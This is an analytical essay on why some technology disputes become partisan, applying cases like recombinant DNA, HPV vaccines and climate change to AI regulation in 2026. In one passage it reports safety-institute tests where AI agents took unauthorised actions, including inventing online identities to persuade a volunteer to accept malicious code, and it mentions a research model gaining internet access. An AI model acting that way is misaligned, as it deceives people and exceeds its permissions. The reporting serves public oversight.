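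AI safety advocates also disagree about whether to work with both parties. Jacob Eliosoff, a crypto investor who gave money to pro-safety candidates, told Curi that he had donated to both Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking the risks seriously. Public First took the same approach. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, argued that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should "boldly" take the other side. Her strategy would deliberately turn a factional dispute into a partisan one. Some Democrats objected to Guardrails because it also opposed members of their party and might have helped elect Republicans less willing to regulate.

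Thomas's side came out of the midterms with the better election record, but it still needs Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 56 seats Democrats would have to win over four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill. Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption of state laws.

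## Which features separate the cases

On the six questions asked of each case, artificial intelligence most resembles climate change, and mirror life matches planetary protection in its quiet decades. The table rewords each question to be answered yes, no or partly. "Partly" covers minor or disputed examples, such as the deaths that some parents blamed on the hepatitis B vaccine.

| Case | Do elected politicians decide? | Would an industry lose heavily from restriction? | Do politicians lead the public debate? | Is there a harm with someone to blame? | Is there a link to an older party quarrel? | Do interested groups campaign politically? | Did the parties divide? |
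|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Planetary protection, to 2015 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gain-of-function research, to 2019 | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Gain-of-function research, since 2020 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Mirror life | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
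| Hepatitis B vaccine, to 1999 | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| HPV vaccine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Ozone depletion | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cases that do not fit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | |

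A case fits a feature when the answer and the outcome are both "no", or when neither is. Answers decided by coin toss would miss five or six of the eleven cases on average, so even the worst feature here does slightly better than chance. But the answers are judgements, and anyone making them already knows how each dispute turned out. Ozone has a "partly" for an older quarrel because limiting CFCs meant regulating business. Changing that answer to "no" would leave the older-quarrel feature with no exceptions.

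### Institutions

Elected politicians made at least some of the main decisions in every dispute that divided the parties. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, suggest why it might matter where decisions are made. In agencies, which tend to hear mainly from scientists and industry, technical arguments carry the most weight. In Congress or the White House, activists and consumer groups can have at least as much influence, and ethical arguments often outweigh calculations of costs and benefits. This explains why a dispute grows when it reaches politicians, but not why it should divide them by party. Congress considered sixteen measures on recombinant DNA without splitting along party lines, and the Senate approved the ozone treaty unanimously.

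A dispute may also reach Congress because it is already heated, rather than becoming heated there. The pairs of states that handled the same vaccine differently are better evidence, though there are only two. The hepatitis B vaccine dispute since 2025 counts against explaining the difference by venue alone, because an expert committee was still making the recommendation while people fought over who sat on it.

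Whether one agency both promotes and regulates a technology is a poor predictor of partisan division. NASA did both for planetary protection, and NIH did both for recombinant DNA and, until 2020, for gain-of-function research, without a partisan dispute. The Atomic Energy Commission did both and lost the public's trust, but the dispute did not split along party lines. Combining the roles seems to matter mostly after something has gone wrong, when the agency needs to defend its past decisions and has no independent reviewer to cite. Even then, separating them protects the regulator only partly, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found after Three Mile Island.

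The breadth of the agenda separates more of the cases. The disputes over recombinant DNA, planetary protection and mirror life had narrow agendas and stayed technical, while arguments about gain-of-function research after 2020 expanded to include lockdowns and school closures and became partisan. The HPV vaccine is the clearest exception. The proposal covered only one vaccine for one age group, but the public connected it to sexual morality.

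### Funding

Public funding helps to explain how some disputes avoided legislation, but it does little to explain which ones became partisan. In the research disputes that stayed technical, one public funder paid for most of the work and could set rules without a new law. But politicians can also attack public funding, as they did over embryonic stem cells and NIH's grant for research in Wuhan. And the parties did not divide over CFCs, which private companies made.

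The prospect of heavy losses for an industry is a better candidate for the feature that separates the cases. The main evidence is that CFC producers had a substitute to sell, while coal companies did not. The hepatitis B vaccine is an exception, since its manufacturers had a large market to lose but the parties did not take sides. Gain-of-function research is also an exception, because it became partisan with no industry at risk.

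Political campaigns also explain some cases but not others. Merck's lobbying made the HPV vaccine dispute worse, and organised efforts to cast doubt on climate science probably influenced Republican politicians. But CFC producers and their customers also formed a lobbying group, and neither party turned against the treaty to limit CFCs. The effect of a campaign is hard to separate from the effect of an industry's potential losses, because the industries with the most to lose usually pay for the campaigns. The AI industry's political spending may divide the parties less than the amounts suggest, since so much of it went to both.

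### What controversial coverage does to readers

Several experiments have tested whether news about a controversy changes people's opinions, which is easier to establish than whether it divides parties. *Controversy Undermines Support For State Mandates On The Human Papillomavirus Vaccine* (Gollust, Dempsey and colleagues, 2010) reports a survey of 598 American adults in the summer of 2009, when the vaccine was seldom in the news. Each read a short invented news item about a bill to require the vaccine for girls. In one version, politicians and medical experts supported the bill. In the other, they disagreed about it, but the item gave none of the opponents' reasons. Support for the requirement was 37.3% among people who read about agreement and 22.8% among those who read about disagreement. The two groups' opinions of vaccines in general did not differ.

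A difference of 14.5 points is large for the effect of reading a few sentences. But no third group read a neutral item, so it is unclear whether the controversy put people off or the show of unity won them over. Both versions also combined politicians with doctors, so the experiment could not separate the effect of political conflict from that of medical disagreement.

Fowler, Nagler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of politicized media coverage*, included a neutral version and tried to separate the kinds of conflict. They surveyed 3,012 adults between 30 June and 6 July 2020. About two thirds read an article on new recommendations for the HPV vaccine, and the rest read one on wearing masks against COVID-19. The vaccine article came in four versions:

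- a plain report of the recommendations and the evidence for them
- the same report with a heated debate and a critical local advocate
- the same report and debate, with the advocate also casting doubt on the science
- the same report and debate, with the critic described as a state senator

The mask article had only two versions, one plain and one combining all these kinds of conflict, because the researchers thought readers in the summer of 2020 could no longer tell the kinds apart. The second version also mentioned President Trump's refusal to wear a mask and disagreement between Democrats and Republicans.

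Every critical version made people more irritated and more confused than the plain report did. Irritation among readers of the mask article was 2.2 on a five-point scale after the plain version and 2.7 after the critical one. But none of the critical versions significantly reduced support for requiring the vaccine or masks. The three kinds of conflict in the vaccine articles had similar effects, so a politician's involvement was no worse than an advocate's.

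The neutral version is one possible reason the two experiments disagree. If the earlier result came mostly from the reassuring item, controversy would make little difference compared with a plain report. The later survey also asked about a different policy, a requirement for boys and girls that let parents opt out. By July 2020, most people had probably made up their minds about masks as well.

Fowler and colleagues also warned some readers, before they saw the article, that people exaggerate disagreements about health for their own purposes. The warning raised irritation among readers of the mask article from 2.70 to 2.95. Among readers of the article with the senator, it reduced confusion about whether childhood vaccines in general are good for children, from 3.36 to 3.07 on a seven-point scale. Most of its other effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

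Real coverage may have a larger effect than a single invented article. Fowler and Gollust (2015), in *The Content and Effect of Politicized Health Controversies*, matched survey answers to news coverage in all fifty states. Where coverage of the HPV vaccine had been more political, people were less supportive of requiring it and less confident in doctors and government. This is a correlation, and states with more political coverage may simply have had angrier disputes. Reporters also kept presenting the vaccine as a political conflict even as they wrote about it less, according to Wesleyan University's *Fowler on the Effects of Politicization of Vaccines in the Media*. The Society Pages notes that in early 2015, stories about measles vaccination still mentioned Michele Bachmann's 2011 attack on Rick Perry.

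Hostile media coverage may reduce acceptance of a technology even when political parties are not involved. In Denmark, about 90% of girls born between 1998 and 2000 had at least one dose of the HPV vaccine, compared with 54% of those born in 2003. *Decline in HPV-vaccination uptake in Denmark* compares vaccination records for 243,415 girls with 8,524 news items and finds that the relationship between media coverage and vaccination changed in July 2013. The vaccine began to attract negative attention that year. Reports of suspected side effects were rising at the same time, so media coverage was probably not the only cause of the decline.

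None of these studies shows news coverage widening a partisan gap. They measured average opinion, and the vaccine article gave no party for the senator. The closest experiment is Kahan and colleagues' study of the HPV vaccine, in which balanced arguments increased disagreement between people with different values, but it did not record participants' party affiliation.

### From science reporters to political reporters

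Nisbet and Huge argue that an issue changes character when political reporters take over its coverage from science and business reporters. Political reporters are more numerous, get more space, and know how to write about who is winning. Science reporters tend to explain the research, which seldom has a clear ending.

Researchers examined 767 articles about genetically modified crops published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1978 and 2004. They scored each article 0 if it didn't mention political strategy and conflict, 1 if it mentioned them, and 2 if they were its main theme. They then compared the average scores with those from an earlier study of news coverage of stem cell research.

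| Measure | Modified crops, 2000–2002 | Stem cells, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles by political and general reporters | 12.1% | 25% |
| Share of articles on the opinion pages | 20.7% | 34% |
| Average score for strategy and conflict | 0.47 | 1.02 |

The comparison fits their argument, but another of their results suggests that the subject matters more than the type of reporter. Political reporters averaged 0.51 for strategy and conflict on modified crops, hardly more than the science writers' 0.40, but 1.6 on stem cells. Editors probably sent political reporters to cover stem cells because politicians were already fighting over them.

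The people mentioned in news stories also change. The University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* describes a study in which Chinn and colleagues searched about 62,000 climate articles from 11 newspapers. Scientists were mentioned more than politicians in the 1980s and 1990s, but politicians overtook them in the 2000s. The partisan gap on whether warming had begun was already growing between 1997 and 2001, so the change in coverage more likely widened the division than started it. However, a yearly average could miss a burst of political coverage, such as the one before the Kyoto negotiations.

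COVID-19 became political much faster than climate change. Hart and colleagues counted an average of 1.59 mentions of politicians per American newspaper article in the spring of 2020, compared with 1.33 in recent climate coverage. Within weeks, COVID-19 coverage had passed the level that climate coverage took decades to reach. Crabu, Giardullo and colleagues (2021) studied coverage in eight Italian newspapers and concluded, as their title puts it, that *Politics overwhelms science in the Covid-19 pandemic*.

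### Modified crops as a check

Genetically modified crops were not among the eight cases, which makes them a fairer test of the features. By 2000, 68% of American soya beans were genetically modified, and the crops attracted fierce opposition. Yet they never became a party issue in the United States, where equal shares of Democrats and Republicans thought modified food was worse for health in 2016.

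In 1986 the Reagan administration divided responsibility for biotechnology among three existing agencies, partly because it feared that Congress would pass a special law. It told the agencies to judge the finished product, not the method used to make it, so they could consider risks to health and the environment but not social or economic effects. Presidents of both parties kept this approach. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, repeatedly proposed bills for labelling and stricter testing, but none passed.

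European governments gave consumer, labour and environmental groups a larger part in decisions about genetically modified crops, and also considered social and economic effects. In 1998 the European Union introduced rules on labelling and tracing that amounted to a moratorium on American imports of these crops. The United States challenged it at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU approved a few products the next spring but left about thirty awaiting approval.

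The StarLink scandal led to only minor changes in US regulation, even though it involved a plausible harm and both a company and an agency were to blame. In September 2000 environmental groups announced that they had found StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide, and other companies recalled similar products. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed three executives and lost an estimated $100 million. In December, reporters revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known since 1997 that the maize was getting into human food.

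In the table, the row for modified crops would read no, yes, no, partly, no, yes, with no party division. The crops are therefore another exception to three features that already had several exceptions: heavy losses for an industry, a harm with someone to blame, and a political campaign. They fit the other three features because agencies made the decisions, politicians said little, and neither party could easily connect the subject to its existing disputes.

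Nisbet and Huge conclude that the industry's supporters kept the issue quiet by keeping it technical, in what Baumgartner and Jones would call a policy monopoly. A study summarised in ISAAA's *Framing of Biotech Issues by Newspapers in Britain, Germany and U.S* (2010) found that when coverage intensified between 2000 and 2002, German newspapers turned to ethics and British ones to public opinion, while American newspapers discussed science and economics. The industry's supporters were also lucky that the news about StarLink corn in taco shells came during the 2000 presidential campaign and the fight over Florida's votes, when the public had little attention left for it.

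The dispute stayed calm partly because, as at Asilomar, people with other objections were left out. For example, the agencies had no authority to consider the fear that a few companies would come to own the world's seeds. Europe's experience shows that including people with such objections can lead to much stricter rules, but not that it would have divided Democrats from Republicans.

### Has everything become partisan?

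The main alternative to all these explanations is that nearly everything in American politics has become more partisan since the 1970s. If so, recombinant DNA may have stayed technical largely because of when the dispute happened. The dates in the table give this some support. Of the five disputes that mostly concern the twentieth century, only nuclear power shows even a moderate party division, and the polls that show it are recent. Four of the other six disputes divided the parties.

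Congress has become more partisan. The share of party unity votes reached a record 85.3% in 2025, and the parties have diverged on environmental votes.

Trust in science has divided by party too, though when the divide appeared depends on the survey question. Conservatives steadily lost confidence in the scientific community between 1974 and 2010, and no single event explains the decline, according to a summary of the sociologist Gordon Gauchat's research in *COVID-19 Echo Chambers*. *The widening political divide over science* extends the analysis to 2024 and finds that moderates have started to lose confidence as well. But in April 2020, 91% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans still had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, according to APS News' *Public opinion divided over role of scientists in policymaking* (2024). The Republican share then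 fell by 22 points in less than two years. By January 2026 the figures were 90% and 65%, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, so the gap had grown from 6 points to 25, with nearly all the change among Republicans.

The partisan gap is wider when surveys ask about strong confidence in science. In 2021, 64% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community, the largest difference in almost fifty years of the General Social Survey, according to the Associated Press's *Americans' trust in science now deeply polarized, poll shows* (2022). But *The surprising truth about trust in science* notes that more than 80% of Americans in the same survey have had at least some confidence since 1973, and attributes the recent fall in strong confidence to a wider loss of trust in institutions.

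General polarisation cannot fully explain why some disputes become partisan, because it does not affect every subject. The partisan gap in the share of Americans who worry "a great deal" about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to Gallup figures cited by the Breakthrough Institute. Near the end of that period, the gap on genetically modified food was 1 point. The gap on building more nuclear plants hardly changed between 2020 and 2025. Mirror life has not become a partisan issue, even during the most partisan years on record.

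Distrust of scientists also does not predict which side each party will take. It might explain why many Republicans want tighter control of gain-of-function research, but on climate change it goes with wanting less regulation. Early opinion on AI did not follow trust in academic science. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found Republicans more sceptical than Democrats of academic science, yet 26% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans were worried about AI turning against humanity. The parties had almost equal confidence in research by private industry, which may help explain their similar levels of worry, since companies develop most AI.

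Polarisation still adds to the existing disputes that a new technology can be drawn into, and since about 2020 one of those disputes has been about science itself.

### Too many features for the cases

Kahan and Landrum recommend studying disputes in which people accepted the scientific evidence alongside those in which they did not. The table follows that advice, but it has far too few rows. If "partly" counts as "yes", the eleven rows contain only eight of the 64 possible combinations of answers, and modified crops add a ninth. These cases don't show what would happen under the other 55. Keeping "partly" as a separate answer makes the problem worse by raising the number of possible combinations to 729.

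Some rows also have identical answers if "partly" counts as "yes". Nuclear power and ozone depletion then have the same six answers, but only nuclear power has a lasting partisan gap, so the yes-or-no answers cannot fully explain the outcomes. In the table as printed, the two rows differ only on how much an industry had to lose. That difference is consistent with the importance of cheap substitutes, but it is only one comparison.

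Elected politicians took part in exactly those disputes that had some link to an older party quarrel, so the table cannot show which of the two matters more. Other comparisons help a little. The contrast between recombinant DNA and stem cells suggests that the older quarrel matters more, while the pairs of states with the same vaccine suggest that the venue does.

With those limits, the six features rank as follows, from the best supported to the least:

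1. A link to an older party quarrel. It has one doubtful exception, fits modified crops and explains the contrast with stem cells. The danger is that people can nearly always find a link once the parties have divided.
2. Party leaders who publicly take opposite sides. The surveys before and after the 1997 climate campaign recorded voters dividing within months, which is better evidence of timing than any other feature has. But leaders on opposite sides are already having a partisan dispute, so this explains how a division reaches voters better than how it begins.
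3. Decisions by elected politicians. The vaccine comparisons support this, though recombinant DNA and ozone both reached Congress without dividing it by party.
4. Heavy losses for an industry. These seem to matter most when the industry has no cheap substitute to sell. Hepatitis B, modified crops and gain-of-function research all count against a general rule.
5. Political campaigns by interested groups. They have about as many exceptions as industry losses, and weaker evidence of a separate effect.
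6. A harm with someone to blame. It has the most exceptions, although COVID-19 suggests that a great enough harm can turn a quiet dispute into a partisan one very quickly.

The order of the first three features is uncertain, and one or two new cases could change it. A broad agenda probably belongs with the first, because it matters mainly when it brings in subjects the parties already dispute. News coverage belongs with the second, since its clearest role is to carry the leaders' messages to voters. A single public funder and an agency with two jobs would both rank below the sixth as explanations of party division, though the agency's two jobs are a good explanation of why people stop believing it.

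## What AI safety can take from these cases

People who want rules for AI have some influence over who makes the decisions, who sponsors the bills, who pays for the campaigns and how many subjects those campaigns cover. They cannot change how much the industry has to lose or undo the parties' older quarrels. Advocates and officials have suggested five ways of using their influence to keep AI safety from dividing the parties. The earlier cases give some support to each suggestion, but for each they also include a similar approach that failed.

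### Independent expert bodies

An expert body would test AI models and publish the results, so that politicians who disagree about what to do at least start from the same facts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) quotes Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded Britain's institute in 2023, as saying that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

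That institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is the strongest of the existing bodies. In May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. It had tested more than 30 models by April, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan's written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

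Some of its findings are embarrassing for the companies. In July its researchers ran AI agents, models that act on their own, through 122 cybersecurity tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that they recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. One agent invented online identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project, but the attempt failed. The researchers had switched off some safeguards, so the tests provide little evidence about ordinary use.

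AISI cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Companies voluntarily let it test their models but do not tell it how they train them. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that could demand access and set conditions for release. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law. In October the government also said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

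AISI has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, but it remains close to ministers. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. He stressed that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had AISI publish a letter it had written to brief him (the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). In the letter, AISI warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A prime minister who disliked that warning could presumably have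 kept the letter private.

The American equivalent has had a much harder time. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and like AISI it has no regulatory power.

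In April 2026 the government hired a director for the center and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials described a request that its staff report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some people think this reporting arrangement could bring the center more money and prominence. Others fear that the White House will soften its findings to please the industry.

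The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and gives its writers no power over companies. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the experts who write it. Because many countries take part, one election is unlikely to end it, though it relies on the British government for its secretariat. It matters only if politicians use it, as Kyle did when he cited its warning that AI models themselves might become a source of danger.

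The federal vaccine committee had decades of authority, but it still became part of a political fight soon after a health secretary replaced its members. The American center has far less reputation to protect it. Making its director hard for politicians to dismiss and legally requiring it to publish would probably help it more than a larger budget.

### Agencies with delegated power

Under this proposal, a legislature would pass one law requiring safety tests, and an agency would set and update the thresholds, so legislators would not have to reopen the argument every time the technology changed. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory federal testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays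 political institutions as slow, but an agency should at least be able to revise a test faster than Congress can amend a law.

The hepatitis B vaccine and modified crops both suggest that delegating decisions to officials can keep a dispute quiet. But most states had given health officials authority over school vaccines before anyone argued about hepatitis B, and the agencies that handled modified crops already existed. No American agency has comparable power over AI. Congress would have to grant that power during the dispute, while companies and campaigners scrutinized the bill.

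An agency can also fail or change direction when a new president appoints its leaders. State laws provide some protection if that happens, which is one reason to resist broad federal preemption. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz (2026), who criticises much else in Anthropic's strategy, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Delegation may also quiet a dispute by hiding it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes a White House order under which companies would voluntarily show the government certain models before anyone else. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. RUSI sees this as part of a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access to AI away from open politics. Keeping the threshold secret prevents people from dividing by party over it, but also from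 objecting if it is a bad one.

### Sponsors from both parties

When politicians from both parties sponsor a bill, their supporters hear the same elite cue. This has worked reasonably well for AI so far. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to put the American testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills on AI developer transparency, four proposed by Democrats, four by Republicans, and one by both parties together.

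The committee got its unanimous vote partly by putting off difficult questions. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the center. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. At the same meeting Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to amend a bill on data centres to cover their effects on nearby communities. Rivas said the Republican majority threatened to pull the bill if she did.

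This proposal still has the best evidence behind it, because the surveys from 1997 and later work on climate change both suggest that voters follow their leaders. Its main weakness is that committee members are not party leaders, and one post from a president can reach more voters than many joint press releases. Bipartisan support can also fade, as it did for environmental protection after both parties backed the 1990 clean air law.

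### Distance from company money

Advocates could refuse donations from AI companies, and officials could give up their shares in them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute. This was expensive, because Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

When Merck campaigned for the HPV vaccine, the medical case was sound, but the company's donations gave people a reason to suspect anyone who argued for the vaccine. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to draw a similar accusation, that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

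Keeping a distance from AI companies is hard, however, because they have the models, the computers and many of the experts. Most AISI staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the United States, much of the money for pro-regulation campaigns came from people at Anthropic, and advocates who refused it would have needed other funding.

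Financial independence from companies would make AI safety advocates more believable, but it probably would not do much to prevent a partisan split. Gain-of-function research became partisan without any company money, and the grant that caused the controversy came from the government.

### A narrow agenda

The last proposal is to campaign only on the most severe risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control, and to leave jobs, bias and data centres to others. The forum essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* takes this position in its title. In related advice, the German Marshall Fund suggests that European officials talk about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy instead of "AI safety", because that term has become contentious in Washington. AISI's remit is already close to the proposal's list of severe risks.

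AI safety advocates can try to keep their proposals separate from older party quarrels, since a link to such a quarrel best distinguished the earlier disputes that became partisan from those that stayed technical. Biologists did much the same when they exempted mirror molecules from their warning about mirror life. Democrats and Republicans are about equally likely to want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, so advocates would start from common ground.

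But people with other complaints about AI will raise them anyway. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told Parliament that AISI's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. AISI concentrates on other dangers, but that is unlikely to satisfy a voter whose daughter appears in one of those images. A narrow campaign would also give up potential allies among people who worry about their jobs or electricity bills. Advocates cannot control how journalists combine the subjects, or stop a president's allies from attacking them personally.

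### The pauses of 2026 and the moratorium of 1974

AI companies have also halted some of their own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause that came after a research model gained limited internet access.

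On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve alignment and protect the model from theft, and that no incident prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, but it kept selling its existing products (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

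| Halt | Who agreed | What stopped | How long | Who could check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists worldwide | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | Other scientists, informally | Delayed research |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | One company | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Mainly the company | A short delay |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | One company | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Mainly the company | A short delay |
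| Anthropic, November 2026 | One company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Mainly the company | Part of its lead over competitors |

Nobody could enforce the 1974 moratorium, but it was hard to benefit from breaking it in secret. Academic biologists build careers by publishing, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI company, however, can sell a model without revealing when the training took place.

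One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic says it is giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators could settle such questions if they are free to publish what they see.

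Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both can be right, because Anthropic loses six weeks while its competitors keep working, and the world gains very little time.

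In 1974 the whole field stopped, and scientists from many laboratories later met at Asilomar to agree on terms for starting again. Anthropic will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough to start again in January. Its delay resembles a company's decision to postpone a product until its own engineers are satisfied. That is sensible, but it is not a moratorium as Berg and his colleagues intended it.

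### How AI differs from the quiet cases

NIH could make rules for most recombinant DNA research because it paid for most of it. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so a government can't enforce rules on them by withholding grants. The commercial stakes are also far larger than they were for biologists in the 1970s. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before Amodei announced the delay, and the company will now have to explain any pause to shareholders.

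Hardly anyone outside a laboratory had knowingly used recombinant DNA in 1975, whereas people use AI at home and at work every day, so a restriction might take away something they like. They may also rely less on politicians to tell them what to think, as seems to have happened with data centres, which most voters in both parties do not want nearby.

Jobs and electricity make the biggest difference. They affect people who would never attend a hearing on laboratory safety, and parties have long fought over wages and prices. The British government is setting aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change work. Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, said AI had grown as a political issue at an "unbelievable" speed.

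Nuclear power and climate change are therefore better guides to AI as a whole than recombinant DNA is. The disputes that stayed technical may still be useful for narrower questions, such as how a company should protect a model from theft or test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Should the argument stay technical?

Keeping a dispute among experts has a drawback, because some of the questions they answer are about values. A test can measure how often a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, but it can't determine how often is too often. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small", but somebody still has to decide how small is small enough and what to give up to get there. NASA's engineers faced the same problem when they had to choose between limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 on the chance of contaminating Mars.

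Experts may also want different things from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, each randomly assigned to put either safety or innovation first. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was weaker among respondents with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job. That group is broader than AI experts but would include most of them. It also preferred government control to company control more strongly than other respondents did, so it did not simply favor the industry.

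Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices, which suggests that a public debate about AI need not follow party lines. But the result is an average across seven countries, which could hide a partisan gap in the United States.

Self-interest is a more serious problem for AI than it was at Asilomar, where critics objected to scientists regulating themselves. Many leading AI safety researchers work for companies that profit from the technology. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, and that the standards it hopes they will copy are "still woefully inadequate". Excluding company researchers would be a mistake, since they know most about the newest models. A better answer may be to have outsiders question the experts and judge for themselves, as the Cambridge review board did in 1976. Even if the outsiders agree with the experts, the public has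 more reason to trust the result.

Some advocates think that politeness between the parties has become an excuse for doing nothing. Three years after it was founded, AISI still depends on companies' goodwill. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its two conflicting jobs for two decades, and Congress broke it up only after critics took their case to the courts and the public. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance wants Democrats to make AI regulation their own cause for much the same reason.

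Others campaign openly without choosing a party. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction, drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Such bills rarely become law, but they give voters something to ask their representatives about. An open political fight need not be partisan, since American voters have rejected data centres in both Republican and Democratic areas.

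Party conflict can also prevent action, as it has for decades on climate change, and a law that only one party supports may not last. How much a law's durability matters depends on when the danger comes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong law passed by one party would prevent 60% of the harm from AI each year, but the other party would repeal it after four years. A weaker law with support from both parties would prevent 30% a year for twelve years. If every year is equally dangerous, the weaker law prevents more of the harm over the twelve years, 30% against 20%. If all the danger comes in the first four years, the strong law prevents twice as much.

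People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have a better case for a partisan fight than those who expect the risk to last for decades. AISI's November letter gives some support to the expectation that it will come soon. It said that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", though it called its forecast highly uncertain. But the strong law has to pass first, and Democrats will not be able to pass one on their own in the United States in 2027.
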